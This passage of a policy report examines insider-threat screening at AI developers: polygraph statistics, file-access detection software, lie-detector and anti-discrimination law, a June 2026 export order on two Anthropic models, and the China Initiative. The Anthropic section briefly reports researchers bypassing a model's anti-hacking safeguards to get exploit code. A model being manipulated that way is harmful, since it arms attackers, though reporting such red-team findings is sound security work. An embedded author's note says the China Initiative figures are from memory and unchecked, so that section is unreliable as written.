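| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from a standard formula, Bayes' rule:

**Chance that a flagged person is guilty = (b × d) ÷ [(b × d) + (1 − b) × f]**

Here *b* is the share of the group who are guilty (the base rate), *d* is the share of guilty people the test flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags (the false positive rate).

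The base rate in the example is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. At the strict threshold, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 1,598 ÷ 9,990, or about 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), which is 0.005. This matches the head count, in which 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. At the lenient threshold, *d* is 0.2 and *f* is about 0.0039, so the formula gives 0.0002 ÷ (0.0002 + 0.0039), or 0.049, which matches 2 spies among the 41 people who fail.

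The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that simply passed everyone would be correct for about 99.9%. Passing is also only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. One in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass. The committee worried that officials would trust a pass and relax other precautions.

The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees. Medicine also uses imperfect screening tests, but usually follows them with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised that a failed test should at most start an investigation.

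### What the department kept, and why

The department at first proposed keeping its polygraph program unchanged. But in September 2003 its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told a Senate hearing that he would cut mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500 and test a small random sample from about 6,000 others. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that testing 5,000 people instead of 10,000 would still wrongly flag about 800 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003).

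McSlarrow conceded the point. He proposed investigating every failed test and never denying access because of the test alone. He added that the department's real rate of failed tests was far below the 16% in the strict example. A lower rate means fewer innocent staff are flagged, but it also suggests a lenient threshold, at which most spies would pass.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and ended general screening without a specific cause. Staff in certain high-risk posts still have a counterintelligence review every five years, but they take a polygraph only in five situations:

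- The review raises unresolved questions about foreign ties.
- Another agency requires a test for joint work.
- Another agency requests one before an employee transfers to it.
- The employee is chosen at random.
- The department is investigating a specific incident.

The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. The provision on who is covered was still in force in January 2025, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph*.

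The random tests were kept for their possible deterrent effect. A test that catches few spies may still discourage people from spying or from applying for the job, and may frighten others into confessing. McSlarrow said that polygraphs at other agencies had led people to admit passing classified information to foreign intelligence services. The National Research Council thought that the tests probably had some deterrent effect, and that unpredictable tests would probably deter more than scheduled ones.

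Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the council's committee, told the senators that the committee had found no scientific evidence that polygraphs deter wrongdoing, partly because nobody had seriously studied the question. Committee members disagreed about whether there was any such effect. Agencies had also told the committee about confessions but had not given it documents it could assess.

Bingaman suspected that polygraphs put off as many good recruits as spies. He said the Atomic Energy Commission gave up general polygraph screening in 1953 because false positives hurt morale and recruitment. The deterrent effect also depends on people believing that the machine works, and laboratory scientists who have read the research are unlikely to believe it. Access logs don't have that weakness, because they do record who opened a file, although Google's logs evidently did not deter Linwei Ding.

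### The same arithmetic at an AI company

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, and three of them steal secrets in a given year. Software that looks for unusual access to files flags 80% of thieves and 2% of innocent people over the year, which would be very good performance. On average it flags 2.4 thieves and about 60 innocent people, so a flagged employee has a 3.8% chance of being a thief.

The company could instead grade its checks by role and check only the 50 people who can reach model weights. It could also act only when a second, independent signal flags the same person. If the second signal is as good as the first, both signals will flag 64% of thieves (80% of 80%) but only 0.04% of innocent people (2% of 2%).

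| Check | Thieves flagged per year | Innocent people flagged per year | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 3,000 staff, one signal | 2.4 | 60 | 3.8% |
| 50 people, one signal | 0.04 | 1 | 3.8% |
| All 3,000 staff, two signals | 1.9 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 50 people, two signals | 0.03 | 0.02 | 62% |

Checking 50 people instead of 3,000 spares about 59 innocent employees a year from suspicion. The one who is still flagged appears just as likely to be a thief as someone flagged in the larger group, because the formula uses only proportions. A smaller group with the same share of thieves has fewer thieves and fewer innocent people to flag, in the same ratio.

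A flag becomes more reliable only if the base rate rises or the test improves. If one of the three thieves were among the 50, the base rate in that group would be 2% and a flag would be right 45% of the time. One of them might be in the group, since a thief who wants the weights will try to get access to them. But the company can't know this in advance, and the other two thieves would not be checked. The better reason to choose a small group is that investigators have time to look into one flag properly.

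Requiring two signals helps much more, although it misses some thieves whom one signal would have caught. The signals must be independent. A researcher who joins a new project will innocently download more than usual and open unfamiliar folders in the same week. If half of the 60 innocent people who set off one signal also set off the other, 30 remain, and only 6% of the people flagged are thieves. A second polygraph has the same flaw, since a nervous person is likely to be nervous again. A download alert and a company register showing an undeclared start-up are much closer to independent.

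Software that wrongly flags 0.1% of staff can produce more false alarms than software that wrongly flags 2%, if the first rate is daily and the second is yearly. At 0.1% a day, the company gets three false alarms a day, or about 750 in a working year.

### What detection software finds

Companies rarely publish how well such software works on their own staff, but Google has. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Google has used since 2018. The software learns which files people with a given role, team and set of colleagues tend to open, then scores each access by how badly the person and the file match. It trains on normal activity and artificial mismatches, so it doesn't need examples of past thefts.

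To test it, 15 Google employees posed as thieves and looked for sensitive information outside their own work, including AI research such as model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues then searched for them amid the real activity of more than 100,000 employees. If analysts had audited the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15. The researchers assumed that an analyst would recognise any thief they audited, so the real figure might be lower.

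This is impressive for such a large company, where ten audits a day cover less than 0.01% of the workforce. But that is still 3,650 audits a year, nearly all of people doing their jobs. The volunteers were not allowed to take any data out of the company, so the exercise measured how well the software detects snooping but not how well it detects copying.

The software also cannot detect someone misusing files that belong to their own work, which matters a great deal for AI developers. Ding's job gave him a reason to read the documents he copied, and Google had been running the software for about four years when he started. Nothing public shows how it scored him. The software can also learn to treat repeated misuse as normal. When the researchers added the staged thefts to the training data as ordinary activity, it still worked with a few copies, but with 256 it did worse than chance.

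Most academic results come from artificial data, usually the CERT dataset of simulated office logs. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists the dataset's limits, including a narrow range of behaviour and a lack of the chat threads and code reviews common in a modern company's records. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that the simulated staff are so predictable that tests on the dataset may understate false positive rates.

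Results get worse on more realistic data. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to simulate organisations of 20 people, some of whom attacked their employer. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on this data, down from 0.99 on the CERT data. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Even 0.83 probably overstates how well the detectors would do in practice, because about a fifth of the simulated log entries belonged to attacks. If a fifth of the invented company's staff were thieves, about 91% of the people its software flagged would be thieves, instead of 3.8%.

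The drop can be much steeper on real logs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran several detection methods on both kinds of data. On the CERT data, a method that combines weak signals found almost half of the attacks with no more than about five false alarms a day. On real login records from Los Alamos, which include staged break-ins, all the methods together produced one useful alert within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. Real staff often log in to machines they have never used before, and a rule that flagged these logins went off 32,000 times a day. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Los Alamos data contain only logins and the staged attackers were intruders, not staff. Still, a benchmark score alone is not a good reason to buy such software. A developer could stage thefts among its own staff, as Google did, and count the false alarms.

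### Whether an AI developer could use a lie detector

The Energy Department could screen its scientists because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 exempts the government. Private employers generally may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test, use the results of one, or punish someone for refusing. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains that the ban covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs. It would probably also cover an AI tool that judged applicants' honesty from their voices in a video interview, but probably not software that scores file access, which doesn't assess whether anyone is lying.

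Several exemptions are of little use to an AI developer. Companies that handle controlled drugs and security firms that guard certain sensitive sites may test some applicants. A guard company working at a data centre might qualify, but the developer that hired it would not. The federal government may also test contractors' employees in some intelligence and defence work, including people with access to top secret information. This could include a few staff at a developer with classified contracts, but the government would run the tests and could not extend them to everyone who handles the company's own secrets.

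One exemption could apply when an employer is investigating a specific economic loss, which under the Act can include industrial espionage. The employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph if it reasonably suspects the employee, who must also have had access to the missing property. It must first give the employee a statement explaining the incident and the grounds for suspicion, and the employee can refuse the test or stop it at any time. Other kinds of lie detector remain forbidden.

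Statistically, this is also where a polygraph makes the most sense. If the evidence already gives a one-in-four chance that an employee is guilty, failing the strict test in the Academies' example raises that chance to about 63%. When the same test screens everyone, a person who fails has a 0.5% chance of being guilty. Even so, more than a third of the suspects who fail would be innocent. The National Research Council also found evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they know they are under suspicion or belong to stigmatised groups. The Act forbids an employer to dismiss someone on the result alone.

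A developer that has lost files usually has better evidence in its own logs, as Google did with Ding.

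## General Motors: export controls and citizenship discrimination

A company that cannot investigate every alert may be tempted to scrutinize its foreign staff more closely. US export law can seem to be a reason for this, because it limits which technology some foreign employees may see, so employers must ask about citizenship to comply. General Motors (GM), which is subject to the same rules as AI developers, asked too many people for too many documents. In 2023 it paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department discrimination investigation.

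### How a sketch becomes an export

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Suppose an engineer at a chip company in San Jose sketches part of an unpublished, export-controlled design on a whiteboard for a new colleague, an Indian citizen on a work visa. The engineer has made an export to India, and the company needs a government licence for the sketch if it would need one to send the design there.

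Under the regulations, a "US person" is a US citizen, a permanent resident (a green card holder), or a person admitted as a refugee or granted asylum, and anyone else is a "foreign person". US persons who work for US companies can see controlled technology without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licences for technology with both civilian and military uses. The definition in its regulation *§ 734.13 Export* covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a company can release technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item or by talking to them. BIS reasons in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that "there is no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side.

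A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country. Published material and research intended for open publication are exempt. An AI developer can't rely on that exemption for its trade secrets because they are unpublished, but plenty of unpublished technology isn't on the control list.

A person's home country is normally the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the UK counts as British. The State Department's separate rules for arms technology are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residence. An employer subject to both sets of rules therefore has a reason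 to ask some foreign staff for their citizenship history. When employers petition for certain work visas, they must also certify on the form whether the worker will need an export licence, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains.

Export controls do not restrict hiring itself. In one example from guidance by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company wants to hire an Indian citizen who spent three years at an organisation on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American technology. BIS says the company may hire him and needs a licence only to share technology that would require one for export to India. If he is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, however, the company needs a licence to show him any technology covered by BIS's rules, because BIS treats this as giving it to his employer. The stricter requirement comes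 from his current employment, since his nationality is the same in both cases.

### What GM asked of permanent residents

GM used to call its export-control check "citizenship verification". The name was misleading, since the check has to establish whether someone is a US person, and many US persons are not citizens.

The Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, GM required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. GM had no export-control reason to require one, because a green card proves permanent residence, and permanent residents can access controlled technology without a licence whatever their nationality. A new hire whose passport had lapsed might have had to apply to a consulate for a new one and wait for it before starting work.

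From at least July 2019 to May 2021, GM also combined its export check with Form I-9, which employers use to verify that each new hire is allowed to work in the United States. Workers can choose which documents to show for the I-9, and many choose ones that don't show their citizenship, but an export check usually requires proof of citizenship or immigration status. As a result, newly hired non-citizens had to produce particular documents, or more documents than the I-9 required.

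GM denied breaking the law, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* notes that nobody had ruled on the allegations. The penalty was trivial for a company of GM's size, but the changes to its procedures were not:

- GM had to stop asking permanent residents for foreign passports.
- It had to run the two checks separately, with a different named employee to answer questions about each.
- It had to store the papers separately, even when someone had shown the same document for both checks.
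- Staff could not write anything about export status on a Form I-9.
- Any form that asked about citizenship for export purposes had to give the legal basis for asking.

For two years, GM also had to send the department a spreadsheet of its new I-9 forms every six months.

When a passport copy is attached to a Form I-9, an investigator can't tell whether the employee offered it or the company insisted on it. Storing passport copies separately from the forms avoids this problem and also gives the people who process work permits less reason to learn anyone's nationality.

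### The guidance and the SpaceX suit

The Justice Department released a fact sheet for other employers along with the settlement. The revised version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), stresses that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements. It advises employers to check only people whose jobs involve controlled items, and to tell them why. It also advises recruiters to explain to candidates that "US persons" include more than citizens.

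Four months after the GM settlement, the Justice Department sued SpaceX. The company had stated in job postings and in public that export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents, although refugees could also see controlled technology without a licence. The department alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and refused to hire or consider them. SpaceX was recruiting rocket engineers, but also cooks, baristas and dishwashers, who are unlikely to need controlled technology.

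No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The company sued, arguing that the system of in-house judges who hear these cases was unconstitutional. In November 2023 a federal court in Texas halted the Justice Department's case while that suit went ahead, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023). In February 2025, under a new administration, the department asked to dismiss its case "with prejudice", meaning it could not bring the same claim again, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reported that the case had ended by early March.

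SpaceX won its injunction by challenging the judges who hear such cases. The court did not decide whom a company may hire, so the Justice Department's reading of export law still stands. But another employer could raise the same objection, and the department may be less willing to bring a case that it could spend years defending.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Justice Department relaunched an initiative against companies that favour visa holders over US workers. The first settlement, with the technology recruiter Epik Solutions, brought in $71,916. Later settlements have been larger. In April 2026 Compunnel, a professional services company, agreed to pay $313,420 over advertisements that excluded citizens and permanent residents, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*. Instacart's October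 settlement over alleged discrimination against US workers was for $5 million, according to *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case* (Budd, 2026).

OpenAI was among these companies. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes how OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig recruited for jobs in which they wanted to sponsor visa holders for permanent residence. An employer may sponsor them only after searching in good faith for qualified US workers. The department found that OpenAI had left these jobs off its careers website, made people apply by post and advertised on the radio late at night. In August 2026 the companies agreed to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten jobs, or more than $320,000 a job, which is close to GM's entire penalty.

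The Justice Department still pursues employers that misread export law, but with less publicity. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists a staffing company that promised in January to train its staff with the export fact sheet. In March, a manufacturer and distributor in Miami promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person. An AI developer can break the same anti-discrimination law by excluding refugees or by favouring the visa holders it already employs.

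### Two laws that protect different people

That law is Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It forbids citizenship discrimination only against certain people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race and national origin, among other grounds, and protects everyone. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* confirms that Title VII covers workers of any citizenship or immigration status.

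| | Section 1324b: citizenship | Title VII: race and national origin |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | US citizens and nationals, many permanent residents, refugees, people granted asylum | Everyone, including visa holders |
| Size of employer | Four or more employees | 15 or more employees |
| Decisions | Hiring, firing, and recruitment or referral for a fee | These, plus pay, assignments and other conditions of work |
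| Main security exception | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the distinction | The person has not met a requirement of a federal security programme |

The U.S. Code's *§ 1324b. Unfair immigration-related employment practices* does not protect permanent residents from citizenship discrimination if they fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. They remain US persons under export law, so the employer still needs no licence for them, and Title VII still applies.

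Section 1324b's exception covers only distinctions that a legal rule or government contract requires, or that the Attorney General finds essential for doing business with government. Export regulations don't require an employer to reject anyone, so they don't meet that test. A contract for classified work that requires US citizens would meet it. An employer may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, but it has to compare their qualifications first.

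Title VII's national-security exception (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2) applies when a person has not met a requirement that a security programme under a federal statute or executive order imposes on a post or its premises. A developer with a classified contract can therefore turn down someone who lacks the necessary clearance. It cannot use the exception to enforce a clearance requirement of its own, even if its fear of espionage is real. The exception also covers only dismissals and refusals to hire or refer someone, and does not mention monitoring, pay or assignments.

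Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1606.5 Citizenship requirements* (2014), a citizenship rule can violate Title VII if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, even though citizenship itself isn't a protected ground. Visa holders may also have a claim under Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that federal courts in California have applied to discrimination against non-citizens.

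The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also focused on American workers. In 2025 it deleted a section on citizenship discrimination from its website, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. The deletion changed neither statute. Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* notes that the EEOC's longer 2016 guidance stayed in effect.

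### Four decisions at an AI developer

A developer that advertises a chip design job as "US citizens only, due to export controls" breaks the law, because export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum the same as citizens. The Justice Department found that Honda Aircraft had published such advertisements after misunderstanding the regulations. Some of them also accepted permanent residents but still excluded refugees. Employers may prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but this doesn't justify the advertisement, which turns people away before anyone has compared their qualifications. The developer could instead write that the job involves controlled technology and that the company may need a licence before giving some staff access.

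After offering someone the job, the developer asks whether they are a US person to find out whether it needs a licence. This is lawful if the job really involves controlled technology and the developer asks everyone it hires for such jobs. The department's guidance doesn't require waiting until after the offer, but waiting is sensible because the answer then can't have affected the decision to make the offer. The situation is harder if the person isn't a US person and a licence could take months. Section 1324b wouldn't stop the developer from withdrawing a visa holder's offer because of their citizenship. Title VII might prohibit the withdrawal if the developer waited for licences for Europeans but never for Indians.

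The same developer now decides to review the file logs of everyone born in one country more closely than those of other staff. Section 1324b doesn't cover monitoring, but Title VII very probably forbids the closer review. A birthplace rule would single out even a US citizen who arrived as a baby and has no other passport. Title VII's national-security exception doesn't cover monitoring, and an employer can't defend intentional discrimination by claiming business necessity. The developer's best argument would be that a log review doesn't harm employees who never notice it. That argument is weaker since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer need show only "some harm" to the conditions of work, not significant harm. Closer review makes a false accusation more likely, and an accused employee can easily lose a project or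 a promotion. The developer could lawfully apply the closer review to everyone who can open the same files.

Finally, the developer takes an engineer, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, off one project because it involves technology that needs an export licence for China. This is lawful, and required unless the developer has a licence. Just Security notes that exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay off the controlled work until BIS decides. The developer can defend its decision because it is based on her current citizenship and a specific licence rule, not her birthplace or ancestry. It would lose that defence if it also removed a Chinese-born permanent resident, who needs no licence, or barred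 the engineer from projects that involve no controlled technology.

### The order of the questions

These answers depend heavily on the order in which a company asks its questions. GM began with people and their passports. It is better to begin with the technology, and many companies write the order down in a technology control plan, a procedure for handling controlled material:

1. Find out whether the technology is controlled, and for which countries.
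2. List the jobs that involve it.
3. Ask the people in those jobs whether they are US persons. If they are, stop there.
4. Ask the others for their latest citizenship or permanent residence, or for all their citizenships if the arms rules apply, and check whether they need a licence.
5. Apply for any licences, and keep those people away from the controlled part of the work until they arrive.

The company should record the answers apart from Form I-9 throughout.

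A developer might have 3,000 staff, 40 of whom work on a controlled chip design. It asks those 40 whether they are US persons, and thirty are. It then asks the other ten for their citizenship. Seven are from countries for which the company needs no licence, and the remaining three have to wait for one. The other 2,960 staff answer no questions about export status. Collecting everyone's nationality at the start would have given the developer no more information that it needed, and would have created a list that a rejected or dismissed employee could use as evidence of discrimination.

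The first step is much harder with an AI model than with a chip design, because a lawyer can classify a design once, but a model produces something new each time someone uses it. Just Security points out that an employee testing what an unreleased model knows about weapons could get a controlled answer, and that the developer can't always predict this. It suggests keeping some foreign staff off tests meant to produce such answers without restricting their other access. That is possible only while the controls apply to particular outputs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly required a licence to release two entire Anthropic models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees.

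## Restrictions by nationality: the June 2026 Anthropic order and the China Initiative

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic employees who worked on the two models. None of the reasons officials gave for the order concerned those employees' conduct. Four years earlier, the Justice Department had closed its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage that had come to worry many innocent scientists. The order shows how a rule based on nationality works in practice. The China Initiative had no formal nationality test, but it lasted long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects of directing suspicion at one country.

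### Eighteen days in June

US officials had already considered barring foreign employees at US developers from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information relayed by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of the president's executive order on AI of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

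On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

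Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass, and that the bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

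More than 80 security executives and specialists asked Lutnick on Sunday 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. By then Reuters had seen the letter. Its report, published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Nearly a week after the order, many Anthropic workers still had little idea of the reasons for it, according to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*.

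Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter let more than 100 US institutions, "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, the model built for the public, so Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use it for four more days, even though they could already use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

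The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models. None of its published commitments covered employee vetting. Foreign engineers had been considered too great a risk on 12 June, and nothing public suggests that anyone checked them before the department lifted the controls.

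### An order aimed at a model

Lutnick said he worried that hostile armies would get hold of a hacking tool. But his licence requirement also covered deemed exports, so it applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as an intelligence officer in Beijing.

Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the military intelligence rule Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, and calls its use against every foreign person in the world unprecedented. Since 2009 the department had also advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Anthropic's customers use its models this way. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

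Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed it, but said the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit who gets a model. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

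Other developers worried about their own staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting.

### What Anthropic's research lost

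Anthropic has not published a figure for the research it lost. Its two statements don't make clear whether its American staff could keep using the models internally after the company switched them off for customers.

*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on a forum for effective altruists written while the models were down, collected guesses that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's staff were foreign. It also cited employees' informal estimate that AI made their work about four times faster, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 times.

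These guesses give a rough upper limit on the loss. Losing a 1.55-fold speed-up cuts a researcher's output by about 35%, and losing a fourfold one cuts it by 75%. If 30% of researchers lost 35% of their output for ten working days, the company would lose about one day of its total research effort. If 70% lost 75%, it would lose about five days. The true loss was probably smaller, because staff could fall back on Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model that the order did not cover. But the calculation leaves out the time that senior engineers spent in Washington and any effect on people's decisions to join or stay at the company.

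A loss of that size is tolerable once, but under a permanent rule foreign researchers would fall behind their American colleagues in every project that used the newest model, and could no longer test or improve it. Gloster, a security specialist, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that broad limits of this kind can "fracture teams".

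### The China Initiative in numbers

[Author's note, to delete once verified: the supplied pages have nothing on the China Initiative. Its cases, figures and studies, the Justice Department's 80% and 60% figures, and the account of Qian Xuesen are from memory and need checking.]

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built their own database for MIT Technology Review. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* reports 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases, about a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft of trade secrets and espionage. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly involving academics accused of hiding from universities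 and grant agencies that they had Chinese posts or funding.

About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. That doesn't make the rest innocent, since some cases were still open and many of the accused hackers lived in China, beyond the reach of US courts. The academic cases are more telling because those defendants could defend themselves, and several of the cases collapsed:

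- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted by a judge in 2021 after a jury failed to agree.
- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.
- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts, but a judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

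Prosecutors did better in cases that alleged theft. In 2021 juries convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted aviation companies, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings.

Of the 148 individuals in the database, 130 were of Chinese heritage. This alone does not prove bias, because a campaign against Chinese espionage would charge many people of Chinese heritage if China recruits mainly among them. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said genuine security concerns had driven its cases, but its name had fed a harmful perception of unequal treatment. In 2024 the House passed a bill to revive the programme under another name, and in 2025 House appropriators called for its return.

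### Fear and departures

Lee and Li surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 US universities for *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021). About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. The comparison group makes the survey more informative than most others like it.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire*. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go, because moving a laboratory and a family is difficult.

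Stanford University's *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024) estimated that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, with two-thirds of those who left going to China. Such estimates rely on the addresses that scientists give in their papers. They can't separate the initiative's effect from those of the pandemic, visa restrictions and China's growing research budgets, which also encouraged scientists to leave. The studies also cover academics in many fields, and AI company staff may behave differently because they earn more and don't depend on federal grants.

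### Testing the argument for a nationality rule

The case for restricting staff by nationality is that some governments direct the theft of technology and can press their citizens, and relatives who still live at home, to help. Nationality is also easy to check, so on this view a developer should keep citizens of those countries away from its most valuable secrets.

Governments sometimes direct trade secret theft, as Xu's conviction shows. The Justice Department used to say that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. Those figures partly reflect where investigators looked. An employer needs to know what share of its Chinese staff will steal, which can't be calculated from figures about accused thieves alone. In the AI cases so far, the judge found no evidence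 that Ding meant to help a government while he was copying files, and xAI accuses Li of taking its secrets to an American rival.

Governments can also pressure their citizens. China has had engineers at private AI companies surrender their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Its power over someone in California is less direct and depends more on relatives, property and plans to return, and a passport is a poor guide to these. You was a naturalised US citizen, so a citizenship rule would have let her through. Export law also allows a Chinese citizen with a green card to see technology that a British colleague on a work visa may need a licence to see.

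A company can easily check its employees' nationality because it has already seen their papers, though Anthropic could not do the same for its customers. But an easy check helps little if it picks out the wrong people. The table below uses the company from the polygraph calculation, with 3,000 staff, three of whom are thieves, and supposes that 300 of the staff are citizens of one country. Nobody knows whether those 300 are more likely to steal than their colleagues, or by how much, so the table covers three assumptions.

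| Risk compared with other staff | Thieves excluded | Innocent people excluded | Thieves who keep access |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same | 0.3 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 5 times higher | 1.1 | 299 | 1.9 |
| 20 times higher | 2.1 | 298 | 0.9 |

Even if the group were 20 times more likely to steal, more than 99% of the people excluded would be innocent, and on average about one thief would keep access. A foreign intelligence service that knew the rule could also recruit someone with a different passport. American citizens have spied for money and out of resentment, as Aldrich Ames did for Moscow.

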